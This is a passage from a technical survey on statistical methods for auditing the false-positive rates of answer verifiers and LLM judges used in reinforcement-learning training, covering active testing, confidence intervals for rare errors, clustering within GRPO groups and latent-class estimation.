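A year later, Kossen and colleagues proposed using the surrogate's predictions for the whole pool as the estimate. This can work well with very few labels, but the surrogate's mistakes bias the result. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) avoids this bias while still using predictions. A model that is cheap to run predicts the loss on every item, and each measured loss is adjusted by subtracting the item's predicted loss minus the average predicted loss over the pool. These differences average to zero over the pool, so bad predictions can increase the variance of the estimate but not bias it.

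Ashouritaklimi and colleagues compared the methods on four tabular datasets and two image datasets, with 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions each. On the image datasets, plain random sampling beat the original form of active testing. They think this was probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly, which led to bad weights. Their own method was more accurate than random sampling in all but one comparison, where the two did about equally well.

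Ashouritaklimi and colleagues derive confidence intervals for active testing, which earlier work had largely neglected. Berrada and colleagues, who extended active testing to large language models in 2025, calculated intervals by resampling the weighted losses. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues object that this treats the labels as independent, although each choice of what to label depends on the previous ones. However, their own intervals are valid only for large samples, and they tested them on losses that vary continuously, which is an easier case than an audit that finds four errors among a thousand labels.

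In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested simpler methods that choose all the labels at once. They estimated an image classifier's accuracy on many tasks, using ten strata based on predictions of where the classifier would be right. The gain over random sampling ranged from none on one task to about tenfold on another. Proportional allocation was never worse than random sampling, but Neyman allocation sometimes was, because poor predictions left too few labels in strata with many errors.

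Fogliato and colleagues found that Neyman allocation became reliable when they used a stronger model's predictions and calibrated them, so that items with a predicted accuracy of 80% were right about 80% of the time. But the calibration used gold labels for half of each dataset, far more than a small audit would have. They recommend proportional allocation as the default, which makes sense when errors are common. When errors are rare and concentrated in a small group, as in the worked example, proportional allocation loses most of the gain.

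Kumar and Raj's results were just as uneven. For one text classifier, estimating accuracy to within one percentage point on average took 284 labels with random sampling, 218 with proportional allocation and 118 with equal allocation. On another dataset, equal allocation was less precise than random sampling for most of the ways they formed strata. For a first audit of a verifier, a sensible compromise is to sample flagged outputs at several times the rate of unflagged ones, while still using most of the labels on unflagged outputs.

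### Targeted labels without weights

As with constructed test cases, the share of faults found by a targeted search isn't the error rate of the whole set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) illustrates the difference. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with tests that decide whether a model has solved them. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised.

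At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

These percentages don't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI selected problems on which models often failed, and tests that reject correct programs cause such failures. The 59.4% corresponds to 82 flawed problems, so at least 16.4% of the 500 are flawed. The 362 unaudited problems could in principle all be sound or all be flawed, so the true share could be anywhere from 16.4% to 88.8%. The 16.4% is not a false-negative rate, because it counts flawed problems rather than rejected correct programs.

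The true share is probably much closer to the bottom of that range, because a model can't consistently pass tests that reject every correct program it writes. But consistent success doesn't prove the tests are fair. OpenAI found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Problems whose tests accept wrong programs are also more likely to be among the 362, because they are easier to pass.

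OpenAI chose the right problems for finding out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. To estimate the share of flawed problems in the whole set, it would also have needed to review a random sample of the other 362. If engineers had reviewed 60 of those and found 3 flawed, each of the 3 would represent about six problems, or about 18 in total. Adding the 82 flawed problems among those OpenAI chose would give an estimate of 100, or 20% of the set.

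## How many labels does it take to bound a rare false-positive rate?

An audit of a very accurate verifier may find no errors, which makes the estimated error rate zero however few outputs people labelled. In Ray's experiments, for example, the SymPy-based verifier accepted none of the 36 incorrect responses that it could parse. Such a result can only give an upper limit on the error rate, and that limit depends on the number of labels.

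### Zero errors and the rule of three

Suppose that a share p of some set of outputs are errors, and an auditor labels n outputs chosen at random. Each one has a probability of 1 − p of not being an error, so the probability of finding none at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the true rate, the less likely an error-free sample becomes. The auditor can rule out every rate at which such a sample would have had less than a 5% chance. The upper limit therefore solves

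(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the 36 responses had been a random sample, the limit would be 8.0%.

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so p is approximately 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced this *rule of three* to medical readers in the 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Even at n = 20, the approximation gives 15%, close to the exact limit of 14%.

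*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

### Choosing the sample size

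If the audit finds k errors, the limit is the error rate at which a sample of that size would have a 5% chance of containing k errors or fewer. The 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7 for one error and 6.3 for two. The table shows how many labels an auditor needs to claim a given limit with 95% confidence.

| Errors found | Rate at most 1% | Rate at most 0.1% | Rate at most 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
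| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 47,437 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 62,956 |

Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many labels. A limit of 0.01% takes 29,956, and if the outputs were as long as those in Li and colleagues' test set, two people labelling them all would each read about 136 million tokens. Limits near 0.01% are therefore realistic only where a program can supply the gold labels.

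The smallest sample in each column is also the one a good verifier is most likely to fail. If the true rate is 0.1%, a sample of 299 has a 26% chance of containing at least one error, and the auditor then can't claim a limit of 1%. Labeling 628 outputs and allowing up to two errors supports the same claim, but the same verifier would fail less than 3% of the time.

The auditor should choose the plan before labelling starts. Someone who finds one error in 299 labels might be tempted to continue to 473 and use the second row of the table. Under this procedure, a verifier with a true rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%, because it gets two chances. (Repeated audits during a training run create the same problem on a larger scale, as a later section explains.)

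Estimating a rare error rate takes more labels than bounding it. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) recommends setting the margin of error relative to the rate, since a margin of one percentage point is useless for a rate of 0.1%. For a rate of one in a million, it calculates that a margin of half the rate takes 15 to 17.5 million observations, depending on the type of interval. Samples of that size contain about 15 to 17.5 errors on average. At a rate of 0.1%, getting that many errors on average takes 15,000 to 17,500 labels, five or six times as many as it takes to put the rate below 0.1% when the sample has no errors.

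### Which interval to report

The limits above are one-sided and allow a 5% chance that the limit falls below the true rate. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate at each end. With zero errors, its exact upper limit solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, which gives about 3.7/n instead of the rule of three's 3/n. An audit report should therefore state which kind of limit it gives.

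Four two-sided intervals are in common use. With x errors in n labels and an observed rate p̂ = x/n, they work as follows:

- The *Wald* interval is the textbook formula, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).
- The *Wilson* interval contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of p̂, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂.
- The *Clopper–Pearson* or "exact" interval uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing x errors or fewer.
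- The *Jeffreys* interval is Bayesian. It starts from a standard prior distribution for the error rate, updates it with the labels, and takes the middle 95% of the result.

The table compares them for a sample of 299 with no errors and for the counterexample audit described earlier, in which 2 of the 101 accepted outputs were wrong.

| Interval | 0 errors in 299 | 2 errors in 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.7% to 4.7% |
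| Wilson | 0% to 1.27% | 0.5% to 6.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 1.23% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 0.84% | 0.4% to 6.2% |

Zouak and colleagues' "false-accept rate" of 2.0% is thus compatible with a true share of wrong outputs as high as 7% among those accepted.

The Wald interval is unsuitable here. With zero errors it has zero width, and with two it includes negative rates. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that its *coverage*, which is how often an interval contains the true rate, can also be poor in large samples. For a true rate of 0.5%, the coverage of the 95% Wald interval rises to 94.5% at n = 591 and then drops to 79.2% at n = 592. The drop occurs because a sample with exactly one error gives an upper limit of about 2.96/n. At n = 592 this limit falls just below 0.5%, so the intervals from all samples with one error,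 about 15% of the total, miss the true rate.

In simulations with five expected errors, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) found that the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 85.8% of the time, even though a common textbook rule allows this interval when the sample is expected to contain at least five errors. The Wilson and exact intervals had similar upper limits, though Wilson's coverage sometimes fell slightly below 95%.

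Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40, and the similar Agresti–Coull interval for larger ones. They call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is never below 95% and often well above it. That criticism is fair when the aim is to estimate a rate such as 30%, but guaranteed coverage is more useful to an auditor who wants to claim that a rate is *at most* 0.1%. The guarantee also adds little width when errors are rare. With no errors in 299 labels, the Clopper–Pearson interval is slightly shorter than Wilson's.

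The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals also have weaknesses near zero. Wilson's coverage falls to 83.8% when the expected number of errors in the sample is about 0.18, because a single error then pushes the lower limit above the true rate. This doesn't affect the upper limit. The Jeffreys upper limit is too low when the sample contains no errors, and Brown and colleagues propose replacing it with the exact upper limit.

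The usual one-sided 95% version of Wilson's interval replaces 1.96 with 1.645, the value that *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* gives for one-sided limits. For 299 error-free labels, it puts the upper limit at 0.90%, while the exact limit is 1.00%. Wilson's limit is too low here, because at a true rate of 0.90%, 299 labels have a 6.8% chance of containing no errors, more than the 5% that a 95% limit allows. The exact limit avoids this problem and is easy to calculate when there are zero errors.

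### Errors per accepted, incorrect or sampled output

Finding no false positives in 299 labelled outputs puts a 1% upper limit on one of three rates, depending on how the outputs were sampled. If all 299 were accepted outputs, the limit applies to the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision. If all 299 were incorrect outputs, it applies to f, the share of incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts. If they were a random sample of all outputs, it applies to the false-positive mass, the share of all outputs that are both incorrect and accepted.

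Labels on accepted outputs also bound the false-positive mass, because the mass equals a(1 − P), where a is the acceptance rate and P the precision. If the verifier accepts 5% of outputs, and 299 labeled accepted outputs include no false positives, the mass is at most 5% × 1%, or 0.05%. A random sample of all outputs would need 5,990 labels for the same bound, and about 5,690 of them would go to rejected outputs, which can't be false positives.

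To get from the mass to f, the auditor divides by the share of outputs that are incorrect:

f = mass / (1 − θ)

The true accuracy θ is unknown, but it can't exceed a + (1 − a)O, where O is the share of rejected outputs that are correct. Suppose the auditor also labels 60 rejected outputs and finds none correct. Then O is at most 4.9%, θ is at most 9.6%, and f is at most 0.05% / 0.904, or about 0.055%. Because this bound combines two 95% limits, its confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. Calculating each limit at 97.5% confidence restores the guarantee to 95%.

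A rough limit on θ is enough when the policy is weak, because nearly all of its outputs are incorrect. The division matters much more for a strong policy. The next table assumes 299 error-free labels on accepted outputs and, for simplicity, a true accuracy equal to the acceptance rate.

| Acceptance rate | Limit on 1 − precision | Limit on mass | Limit on f | Labels for the same mass limit from a random sample |
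|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 598 |
| 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 9% | 332 |

In the last row, only a tenth of the outputs are incorrect, so the verifier could accept 9% of the incorrect outputs and still have a precision of 99%. Lowering the upper limit on f to 1% would take labeling about 2,700 accepted outputs and finding no false positives.

Directing labels at likely errors, as in the previous section, doesn't improve a limit based on finding zero errors. In that section's example, Neyman allocation gave 255 labels to the flagged 5% of accepted outputs and 745 to the rest. If we find no errors among the 1,000 labeled outputs, any errors could all be in the unflagged group, which has fewer labels for its size. The limit is then 95% × 3/745, or 0.38%, compared with 0.30% for a simple random sample or proportional allocation.

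Combining separate limits for each stratum also wastes labels. If ten strata of equal size each have 299 error-free labels, each stratum's limit is 1%, and so is the average. Pooling the same labels into one proportional sample of 2,990 gives a limit of 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level.

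### Several outputs from the same prompt

All these formulas assume that the labelled outputs are independent. GRPO produces a group of rollouts for every prompt. Labelling whole groups saves expert time, because the expert works through each problem only once, but it can violate this assumption. Rollouts for the same prompt often share the features that cause a verifier to fail, such as an answer written as a fraction, so if the verifier misjudges one, it will probably misjudge others.

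Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how strongly verifier errors cluster within a group. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, answered problems from GSM8K, MATH and DeepMath-103K eight times each, producing 24,998 complete groups. Four rule-based verifier configurations scored the answers. Xin calculated the *intraclass correlation* ρ, which is 0 if two errors are no more likely to occur together within a group than across groups, and 1 if each group consists entirely of errors or entirely of correct verdicts. The estimate was 0.530 (95% interval 0.500 to 0.560).

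Survey statisticians convert such a correlation into a *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. With k labels per prompt,

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

For groups of eight, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.53, or about 4.7. The eight outputs carry as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones, and 800 labels on 100 prompts carry as much as about 170. If the auditor finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.4% if the auditor ignores the clustering and 1.8% if the auditor uses 170 as the sample size.

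The second figure is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes variances, not the chance of an error-free sample. Counting prompts instead of outputs gives a safer limit that needs no estimate of the correlation. The share of outputs that are errors can't exceed the share of prompts with at least one error in their group. If the groups for 100 randomly chosen prompts contain no errors, both shares are at most 3%.

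Xin warns that the correlation may partly reflect differences in difficulty between prompts. Suppose a verifier misjudges half of the outputs on 10% of the prompts and none on the others, and that its errors on any one prompt are independent. The correlation across the whole set would still be 0.47, because errors occur only on the difficult prompts. The cause of the correlation matters for theories of training that assume independent errors for a given prompt, and Xin explicitly does not claim to refute those theories. It doesn't affect the size of an audit, because labels on the same prompt are redundant either way.

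It is less certain that 0.530 applies to rare false positives. Xin calculated it from rule-based verdicts and reference answers, without using the human labels collected for another part of the study. Rule-based verifiers also tend to err by rejecting correct answers, so false positives may cluster differently. Even within the study, the correlation depended heavily on the form of the answer:

| Form of answer | Groups | Correlation | Design effect for eight outputs |
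|---|---|---|---|
| Number with a unit | 2,444 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Trailing whitespace | 1,723 | 0.09 | 1.7 |
| Fraction | 3,826 | 0.47 | 4.3 |
| Interval or tuple | 147 | 0.66 | 5.6 |
| Square root | 270 | 0.69 | 5.8 |

A small pilot may miss the clustering entirely. For large numbers, Xin's estimate was 0.0 after 29 groups and 0.660 after 243. An incomplete run with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave 0.657 overall. Xin did not calculate an interval for that estimate, and the larger model was also compressed, which makes the two runs hard to compare.

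Labelling one output per prompt avoids the problem. A random sample from a large training log comes close to this. If a log contains 500,000 rollouts in groups of eight, a random sample of 299 will on average include fewer than one pair from the same prompt. An auditor who picks prompts first and then one accepted output from each has to correct for the number of accepted outputs per prompt, because otherwise a prompt with one accepted output counts as much as a prompt with eight. Prompts generated from a common template can cluster in the same way, in which case the auditor should treat the template as the unit.

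Labelling a second output per prompt is sometimes worthwhile. If reading a prompt takes as long as judging r outputs, the most efficient number of labels per prompt is √(r(1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ at 0.53, this is about 1.9 even when r is 4, so labelling more than two outputs per prompt would waste effort.

### From a limit to a number of rewarded errors

A limit on f is easier to judge when a developer converts it into the number of wrong outputs that training may reward:

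rewarded errors = rollouts × (1 − θ) × f

In a run with 500,000 rollouts, half of them incorrect, a false-positive rate f of 0.1% means that the verifier rewards 250 incorrect rollouts. If we label 299 incorrect outputs and find no false positives, we can only bound f at 1%, so the verifier could reward as many as 2,500. Bounding f at 0.01% takes almost 30,000 such labels, and the verifier could still reward 25.

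A random sample of reasonable size cannot show that a run has no false positives. If exactly one accepted output is wrong, the probability that the sample misses it equals the share of accepted outputs left unlabelled, so an auditor would have to label 95% of all accepted outputs to be 95% sure of catching it.

The effect of the 250 errors also depends on how they are distributed. If each occurred in a different group, they would affect 250 of the run's 62,500 groups. If they occurred five per group, they would affect only 50, but the update would reinforce five wrong outputs at once in each of those groups. Gupta and Joshi list the interaction between correlated errors and group size as unexplored.

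These counts are worst cases, and a developer who treats them as forecasts can make poor decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) that upper limits chosen to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. Suppose verifier A made no errors on 299 incorrect outputs and verifier B made 20 on 3,000. The one-sided limits are 1.00% for A and 0.97% for B, so a developer who compared limits would choose B. Yet B's observed error rate is 0.67% and A's is zero. A's limit is higher mainly because fewer of its outputs have been labelled.

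Winkler and colleagues recommend a Bayesian estimate based on everything the analyst knows, since it is "better to be candid than conservative". For verifier A, the Jeffreys prior gives an expected f of 0.17%, or about 420 rewarded errors in the run above. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives 0.33%, or about 830. Both priors are meant to be neutral, but with so little data, one gives an estimate about twice the other. A developer who uses such an estimate should therefore explain the prior and report the exact limit beside it.

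### What an error-free audit supports

Suppose that 299 accepted outputs, drawn at random from one checkpoint's rollouts, are all correct. The developer can then claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the outputs accepted from that checkpoint on those prompts were wrong. This means that if more than 1% had been wrong, an audit of this size would have found at least one error at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true share is at most 1%, because that probability would depend on a prior.

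The limit assumes that the gold labels are correct. If labellers miss one in ten wrong outputs, it rises from 1% to 1.1%, and errors they share with the verifier can raise it much further. The limit also doesn't apply to a later checkpoint or to outputs that a policy has learned to produce because the verifier wrongly accepts them.

The sample must also be random. Over ten runs, Ray's strict arithmetic verifier accepted none of 1,200 incorrect cases. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.25% on its false-positive rate, but a program generated those cases, so the limit doesn't apply to a policy's outputs.

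A limit for the whole set also does not apply to each part of it. If only 10 of the 299 outputs were geometry answers, the audit still allows for up to 26% of the accepted geometry answers to be wrong. A developer who wants a limit of 1% for geometry needs 299 error-free labels on accepted geometry answers alone.

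## What does disagreement between verifiers reveal?

Gold labels take experts' time, but a second verifier can score every output of a training run automatically. When two verifiers give opposite verdicts on an output, one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the share of outputs on which they disagree.

### Bounds that need no assumptions

Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of all outputs that verifiers 1 and 2 misjudge, and b the share that both misjudge. Outputs that both misjudge count towards both error rates but cause no disagreement. The verifiers therefore disagree on a share

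d = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

Since b lies between zero and the smaller of the two error rates,

e₁ + e₂ ≥ d and |e₁ − e₂| ≤ d

Suppose we know from gold labels that a reference verifier misjudges at most 1% of outputs, and a second verifier disagrees with it on 5%. The second verifier's error rate is then between 4% and 6%. If we knew nothing about the reference verifier's error rate, we could conclude only that at least one of the two verifiers misjudges 2.5% of outputs or more.

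Walter and Irwig, who reviewed the same problem in medicine, warn that assuming one method is free of error biases the estimated error rates of the others. Here, treating the reference verifier as perfect gives the other verifier an error rate of 5%, which is off by at most one percentage point. But if the two verifiers disagreed on only 0.5% of outputs, the other verifier's error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 1.5%. A reference verifier can therefore be used to measure only error rates well above its own.

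The direction of the disagreements narrows the bounds further. Suppose that the cheaper verifier accepts 4% of all outputs against the reference's verdict and rejects 1% against it. It then wrongly accepts between 3% and 5% of all outputs and wrongly rejects between 0% and 2%. True accuracy is within one point of the reference's acceptance rate, so if the reference accepts half of the outputs, the cheaper verifier's f is between about 6% and 10%.

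Low disagreement does not show that either verifier is accurate. Two copies of the same program never disagree, however often they are wrong. The equivalent rewrites in Xin's audit, on which every failure is an error, are a less obvious example. The last column of the table is calculated from the formula for d.

| Pair of verifiers | Disagree | Fail on | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify for plain expressions; math-verify for LaTeX | 49.9% | 58.3%; 20.1% | 14.3% |
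| math-verify for LaTeX; string normaliser | 31.4% | 20.1%; 13.0% | 0.9% |
| Cascade; string normaliser | 0.4% | 12.7%; 13.0% | about 12.6% |

The two set-ups of math-verify disagree on half of the rewrites, so even without gold labels it would be clear that at least one of them misjudges a quarter or more. (Some of these rewrites are of kinds that the plain-expression set-up isn't meant to handle.)

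The cascade and the string normaliser disagree least, on 0.4% of rewrites, but share almost all their errors. Xin calculated that rate only from rewrites on which both returned a verdict. The cascade crashed on the other 3,967, and the string normaliser must have rejected nearly all of those. If the training code gives crashes zero reward, the policy gets no reward for nearly all of these correct answers with either verifier.

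### Estimating error rates without gold labels

Statisticians have methods that go beyond bounds and estimate each verifier's error rates from the verdicts alone. They call these *latent-class* methods, because the class of each output, correct or incorrect, is hidden. The standard versions assume that errors are *conditionally independent*: among correct outputs, knowing that one verifier made a mistake says nothing about whether another did, and the same holds among incorrect outputs. The share of outputs that two verifiers both accept is then

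θ(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) + (1 − θ)f₁f₂

*Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests are enough to estimate the error rates of both if doctors apply them to two populations with different rates of the disease. Each population supplies three independent numbers: how often both tests are positive, how often only the first is, and how often only the second is. That gives six numbers for six unknowns, which are two error rates for each test and the share of sick people in each population.

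For verifiers, the two populations could be an easy and a hard set of prompts. But *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a comparison of livestock tests, explains that the method also requires each test to have the same error rates in both populations. That assumption is doubtful for verifiers, because their recall can depend on the type of prompt. For xVerify-9B-C, recall differs by almost 40 points between physics and mathematics.

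A third verifier removes the need for a second population. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives the general condition that R tests need at least R/(2^(R−1) − 1) populations, which is two populations for two tests and one for three.

### A worked example with three verifiers

Suppose three verifiers score the same 10,000 outputs, of which 2,000 are correct. The auditor sees the fourth column but not the fifth.

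| Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 | Verifier 3 | Outputs | Correct (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | accepts | accepts | 1,304 | 1,296 |
| accepts | accepts | rejects | 476 | 324 |
| accepts | rejects | accepts | 176 | 144 |
| accepts | rejects | rejects | 644 | 36 |
| rejects | accepts | accepts | 216 | 144 |
| rejects | accepts | rejects | 1,404 | 36 |
| rejects | rejects | accepts | 304 | 16 |
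| rejects | rejects | rejects | 5,476 | 4 |

Verifiers 1, 2 and 3 accept 26%, 34% and 20% of outputs. Verifiers 1 and 2 both accept 17.8% of outputs, whereas they would both accept 0.26 × 0.34 = 8.84% if their verdicts were unrelated. They overlap more than that because both respond to whether an output is correct. The difference, c₁₂ = 0.0896, is the covariance of their verdicts. The covariances for the other pairs are c₁₃ = 0.0960 and c₂₃ = 0.0840.

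If errors are conditionally independent, each covariance depends only on the true accuracy and the two verifiers' values of Youden's J:

c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ)J₁J₂

Multiplying two covariances and dividing by the third isolates one verifier:

c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = θ(1 − θ)J₁² = 0.1024

The square root is 0.32 for verifier 1, and the same calculation gives 0.28 for verifier 2 and 0.30 for verifier 3. Each number is that verifier's J multiplied by √(θ(1 − θ)).

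To find θ, the auditor uses the share of outputs that all three accept, 13.04%. Subtracting each acceptance rate times the share that the other two verifiers both accept, and adding twice the product of the three acceptance rates, gives the three-way version of a covariance:

0.1304 − 0.26 × 0.152 − 0.34 × 0.148 − 0.20 × 0.178 + 2 × 0.26 × 0.34 × 0.20 = 0.0403

Dividing this by 0.32 × 0.28 × 0.30 gives 1.5. In theory the ratio equals (1 − 2θ)/√(θ(1 − θ)), which is 1.5 when θ is 20%. Since √(0.2 × 0.8) is 0.4, the J values are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.75. The identities from the first section, f = a − Jθ and m = 1 − f − J, then supply the error rates:

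| | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 | Verifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| m | 10% | 10% | 20% |

These are the rates used to create the example. The same counts also fit a policy with a true accuracy of 80% and three verifiers that are wrong more often than right, so the auditor has to assume that most of the verifiers have a positive J.

Real samples are noisy, and there may be more than three verifiers or more than two possible labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a general procedure, which they developed for errors in patient records. It alternates between calculating each output's probability of being correct from the estimated error rates and recalculating the error rates from those probabilities. In the example, the 476 outputs that only verifier 3 rejects would each end up with a 68% probability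 of being correct. A majority vote would label all of them correct, although 152 are not.

Rare errors are hard to measure this way even when the assumptions hold. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test, simulated samples from two populations of equal size. With 50,000 samples in total, it could estimate a specificity of 99.9% (an f of 0.1%) only to within about 0.4 percentage points. Gold labels on 25,000 incorrect outputs would reduce that margin to about 0.04 points.

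### The same verifiers with a shared blind spot

Now suppose that the three verifiers share an answer key that contains mistakes, with everything else unchanged. Of the 8,000 incorrect outputs, 800 match a wrong entry in the key. The verifiers treat these outputs like correct ones, so verifiers 1 and 2 each accept 90% of them and verifier 3 accepts 80%.

| | True value | Latent-class estimate |
|---|---|---|
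| f, verifier 1 | 18.0% | 10.0% |
| f, verifier 2 | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| f, verifier 3 | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| True accuracy θ | 20.0% | 28.0% |

The method puts the 800 outputs in the same class as the correct ones, because all three verifiers respond to both in the same way. It therefore misses the errors on these outputs and overestimates the policy's accuracy. Verifier 3's real false-positive rate is two and a half times the estimate.

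More outputs would only make the wrong estimates more precise. A fourth verifier would normally allow a check of the model, because there would be more observed numbers than unknowns, but if it used the same key, the model would fit perfectly and the check would not reveal the error. No calculation based on the verdicts alone can separate these 800 outputs from correct ones.

Some latent-class models allow for dependence between tests, but they have more unknowns to estimate. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, a study of tests for a pig disease, cautions that the estimates always depend to some extent on the chosen model. In Xin's audit, assuming conditional independence underestimated how often one pair of verifiers failed together and overestimated it for another. Under that assumption, the cascade and the string normaliser would both fail on 1.7% of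 the equivalent rewrites, but they both failed on about 12.6%. The predicted figure for the string normaliser and math-verify's LaTeX set-up was 2.6%, and the actual figure was 0.9%.

### Nine judges with about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far nine language-model judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were from independent. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of the three datasets in ChaosNLI, where 100 people had labelled each item, and counted the majority label as correct. Kohli also tested the judges on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a judge chooses the better of two responses.

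For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation φ between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges err on the same items. A formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish then converts the average correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

This is the number of judges, k, divided by the design effect from the previous section, calculated with judges in place of outputs. On the first dataset, MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13 = 2.18 votes. At that correlation, any number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

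Kohli also simulated how accurate a majority vote would be if each judge kept its own pattern of errors but erred independently of the others. Kohli grouped the items by how much the human labellers disagreed, to account for some items being harder than others.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
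| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Other ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap between the majority vote and the simulation. Dawid and Skene's method did best on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5% of the gap, but on MNLI it was less accurate than a plain majority vote. Weighting judges by their accuracy closed less than 1% of the gap on MNLI, even though it used gold labels to set the weights. A third method, which chooses weights from the error correlations, closed 20.6% on RewardBench but was less accurate than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

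Agreement among all nine judges was also weaker evidence than it appeared. On MNLI, they gave the same label to 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though they didn't always choose the same wrong label. A verifier has only two possible verdicts, so judges that are all wrong must also agree. With the same pattern of errors, nine judges choosing between "correct" and "incorrect" would have been unanimous on 341 items and wrong on 51 of them, or 15%.

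Many of these items have no clear answer, which probably explains some of the shared errors, but not all. Kohli deliberately included equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement, and for 22 of the 51 items, no label had the support of half the labellers. But on 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges were still worth only 2.67 votes, and they were worth even fewer on RewardBench, whose answers don't depend on annotators' votes.

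Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a model family than between families, and pairwise correlations ranged from 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who wants a second judge with different weaknesses therefore has to measure the correlation, which requires gold labels. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation on MNLI to 0.456.

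### Modelling the shared causes

Judges may share errors because they all prefer longer answers or a certain style. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to estimate such influences, which they call confounders, and separate them from true quality. Their method works in three steps:

- It takes the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and splits it in two. One part describes direct links between particular judges, and the other describes hidden factors that affect many judges at once.
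- It then estimates the hidden factors. For numerical scores, the second part of the matrix is enough. For yes-or-no verdicts, the method forms three groups of judges without direct links and analyses how the groups' scores vary together, much as in the three-verifier example.
- Finally, it decides which hidden factor is quality. By default it chooses the factor with the strongest influence across the judges, though a small set of human-labelled items can guide the choice instead.

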